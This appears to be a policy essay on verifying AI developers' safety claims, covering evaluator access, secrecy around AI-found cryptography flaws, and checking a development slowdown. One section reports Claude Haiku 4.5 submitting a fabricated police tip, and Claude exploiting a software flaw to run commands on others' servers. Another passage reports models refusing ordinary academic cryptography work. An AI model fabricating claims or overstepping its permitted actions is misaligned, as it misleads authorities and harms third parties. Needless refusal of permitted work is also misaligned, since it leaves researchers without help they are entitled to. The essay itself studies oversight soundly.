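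Inspection is also less likely at an AI company than under an arms deal, because the company gains little from a check on a claim that customers already believe. Both countries gain from an arms deal, which gives each a reason to allow inspection.

The comparison works best for an agreement between rival governments. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful models, Chinese inspectors at an American company would work for the government most interested in its secrets, and American inspectors in China would pose the same problem. Cryptographic proofs could reduce this problem for a few narrow claims, because they reveal almost nothing beyond the claim being checked.

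### A rule for widening access

In most other cases, someone has to weigh the value of a better check against the risk of a leak. A simple rule is to keep widening access as long as

added chance of catching a false claim × harm avoided > added chance of a leak × cost of the leak

Suppose a company says its new model is safe to release. The numbers here are invented. The claim has a 10% chance of being false, and a false claim that nobody catches would do $500 million of harm. A leak would cost $300 million. The table shows what each further step would add.

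| Step | Chance of catching the claim if it is false | Added benefit | Added chance of a leak | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model through an API before release | Rises from 0% to 30% | $15 million | 0.1% | $0.3 million |
| Also read selected records and interview staff | Rises from 30% to 70% | $20 million | 2% | $6 million |
| Also open every file the company has | Rises from 70% to 80% | $5 million | 4% | $12 million |

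In the second row, the benefit is 10% × 40% × $500 million, or $20 million, and the cost is 2% × $300 million, or $6 million, so access to records and staff is worth having. Opening every file isn't worthwhile, because it exposes a lot more and adds only a little to the evaluator's chance of catching a false claim.

The company would calculate differently if it bore 90% of the cost of a leak but only 5% of the harm from a false claim, with most of that harm falling on other people. It would still agree to the API test, which would bring it $0.75 million in benefits at a cost of $0.27 million. It would refuse to share records, which would bring it $1 million in benefits at a cost of $5.4 million. Society as a whole would lose $14 million from the refusal, even though the company had told no lies and judged its own interests correctly.

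A fine of more than $4.4 million for refusing access would change the company's decision, but a fine for false claims might not, because the company would risk that fine only by letting the evaluator in. This example suggests why it is useful that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine developers for refusing access.

Real companies also care about their reputations and what legislators might do, which may be why Anthropic has given METR far more access than a company in this example would. But a company that wants to protect its reputation from bad findings could also withdraw access just when an evaluator discovers something important.

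### When a leak hurts the public

The example treats a leak mostly as the company's problem, but the public would also suffer if the leak showed a less careful rival how to build more powerful models sooner. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report.

This could reverse the result. In the example, access to records stops being worthwhile if a leak would cost more than $1 billion in total, rather than the assumed $300 million, because 2% of $1 billion is $20 million. Someone who thinks a faster AI race could end in catastrophe would easily accept a figure that high. But that person should probably also raise the $500 million on the other side, because a false safety claim about a very powerful model could also be catastrophic.

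Making a leak less likely strengthens the case for a check, whichever figures are right. If having evaluators read the records in a supervised room halved the added risk from 2% to 1%, the check would be worthwhile unless a leak would cost more than $2 billion. Publishing the records would make disclosure certain, so under the same rule it can be worth showing them to a vetted evaluator but not worth publishing them.

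### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Their statement doesn't name any affected algorithm.

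The case against publishing the methods is very strong. Attackers could use them at once, while defenders need time to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own replacement work forward "from several years out to the first half of 2027", and plenty of organisations will be slower. The public can also follow the most important advice, to move to newer encryption, without knowing how the attacks work. Whether to name the affected algorithms is less clear. Naming them would help organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also show attackers where to look.

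Secrecy still has a drawback, because outsiders can't check the companies' claim that the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat. Even the government's description was hard to follow. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive data. A threat can be significant without being immediate, but a bank deciding how much to spend this year would want to know more.

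*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but not slower research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that defenders may need time to assess a discovery and prepare for it. But modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and a mathematical discovery may not stay in one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography.

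The companies say that two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months of each other. If so, a third might soon do the same. Secrecy may therefore give defenders only limited time, which is still valuable if they use it.

Anthropic handled another set of results more openly. Its papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, included a new quantum attack. Anthropic showed the results to several members of an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), on 16 November and published them two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day as the papers. The panel concluded that the attack was far too slow to threaten current US standards. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions. The panel recommended continuing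 the move to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the older systems much more easily.

A small panel of experts saw the results first, and then everyone could check both the results and the panel's opinion of them. The companies could not yet safely make the secret weaknesses public, but they could let a small group of independent cryptographers, bound to confidentiality, check whether the threat is in fact not immediate. The joint statement mentions sharing the findings only with the government.

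CIRG also asked AI companies to share which systems they had tried to break, which had resisted, and how much effort they had spent. Failed attacks are useful to know about because a system that survived months of work by a powerful model deserves more trust than one that survived an afternoon. Attackers would also learn which systems to avoid, but that harm seems small compared with the benefit of knowing which systems to rely on.

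### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page didn't contain one.

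The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and published a report two days later. That was 81 days after Claude sent the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

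Under the access rule, telling the police privately that the tip was false would clearly have been justified. It would have revealed no valuable secret, so even a small benefit would have been enough, and it could have saved detectives from following a false lead. The tip did little harm only because a spam filter happened to stop it.

The police complained about both detection and reporting, which are separate failures. If Anthropic didn't discover the tip until October, better monitoring would have helped, but more openness wouldn't have. If it knew in August, it had no good reason to wait. A company can easily settle such questions by publishing the date it discovered an incident.

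Secrecy was easier to justify for some of the other incidents Anthropic disclosed that day. In some, Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company left out the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing their weaknesses, and because they had asked it to. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Naming a server before its owner had fixed the flaw would have invited attacks. That justified delaying public disclosure, but the owners needed to know as soon as possible.

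### How would anyone confirm a slowdown?

"Pacing" means deliberately slowing the development of more powerful AI. Dario Amodei has called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that help build better ones, and a company could also voluntarily promise to slow down. How hard that promise would be to check depends on what the company agrees to limit.

A limit on compute would be the easiest to check, but a company could respect it and still make rapid progress with better methods. If algorithms kept improving as fast as they did from 2012 to 2023, a company that kept its compute constant for a year could, by the end of it, do work that would have taken almost three times as much compute at the start.

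To confirm that the company had really slowed down, an outsider would need to see most of the following.

| Evidence | What it would help to confirm | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All the company's data centres and rented chips | No training is happening at an undeclared site | Low for large sites, higher for contracts and prices |
| Chip-hours spent on training, experiments and customers | The company hasn't moved compute into development | Medium, but yearly totals reveal little |
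| Start date, end date and size of every large training run | The company isn't training a bigger model than it promised | High before a launch, lower afterwards |
| Test scores of unreleased models, and when staff first used them | Models are improving more slowly | High |
| Measurements of how much better the training methods have become | The company isn't making up for less compute with better methods | Very high for the methods, lower for a rough total |
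| Records of how much research AI is doing | AI isn't speeding up its own development | High if they describe the work, lower for totals |
| Private interviews with staff | The records are complete | Depends on the questions |

A limit on compute alone wouldn't require inspectors to see the most sensitive evidence, which is about methods. The great powers made a similar choice between the world wars when they limited large warships. A compute limit would be a reasonable first step, as long as nobody mistook it for proof that AI progress had slowed.

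Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden work from permitted work. This is difficult because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and an experiment meant to make a model safer may also make it more capable. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this problem in arms control, where states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

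A company would probably slow down only if its rivals did too, so each would want proof that the others had slowed down. Giving that evidence directly to competitors would expose the companies' secrets. An independent body could instead inspect all of them and publish only whether each had kept its promise to slow down.

Reports of a much narrower slowdown showed how little outsiders can confirm. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause work that could help break encryption, partly because officials feared China would steal it. It was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The next day, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, wrote that Reuters had confirmed a pause at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for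 one, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

Satellite images wouldn't help check this pause, because a mathematician can work on encryption with an existing model, without a new training run. An inspector would need the logs of what staff had asked the company's internal models. Those logs might contain the attacks the government wants to keep secret, so perhaps only government inspectors with security clearance could read them.

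### What the two sides disagree about

Sam McCandlish and Pip White of Anthropic have defended the redactions to METR's report as a way to avoid helping other developers. The best argument for their position is that a company can publish withheld evidence later but can't take back a method once a rival has learned it. METR has also read the evidence and published its conclusion, so the gain from letting more people see the evidence may be fairly small.

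Ajeya Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, and Liam Byrne wants a parliamentary committee to receive information that can't be made public. They can argue that Anthropic is a poor judge of how much secrecy is justified, since it would suffer much of the harm from a leak but little of the harm from a mistake about safety. More readers would also find more mistakes. METR found mistakes in Anthropic's staff survey, and another expert might find something that METR missed.

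In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but warns that restricting the use of AI models could be a catastrophe for public research in cryptography. Some of Grubbs's colleagues say that models now refuse to help with ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. If such refusals spread, the companies and the NSA could end up employing most of the people who can judge whether an encryption system is safe.

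The two sides agree on more than these arguments suggest. Bengio and colleagues, whose contributors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, think companies and countries often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". The dispute is mostly about where those areas begin and who should decide.

Who should decide depends partly on values, and people disagree about those in ways that more data wouldn't settle. Byrne thinks elected representatives should be able to see evidence about a serious risk even if the evidence's owner objects, while someone who gives more weight to property rights might want proof of wrongdoing first. People also differ on how much guaranteed harm to a company they would accept to avoid a small chance of disaster, and on whether the public has a right to know about a danger it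 can do nothing about.

Other disagreements are about facts, such as how often company claims are false, how soon a rival would discover a secret anyway, and how much a vetted inspector could reveal. The intellectual-property argument depends on the premise that visitors can take secrets away with them, which could be tested. A company could let an experienced outside engineer read its sensitive records for a day in a supervised room, without taking notes, and then ask the engineer to help a separate team reproduce their contents. If the team failed, the company would have a much weaker reason to keep inspectors away from those records.
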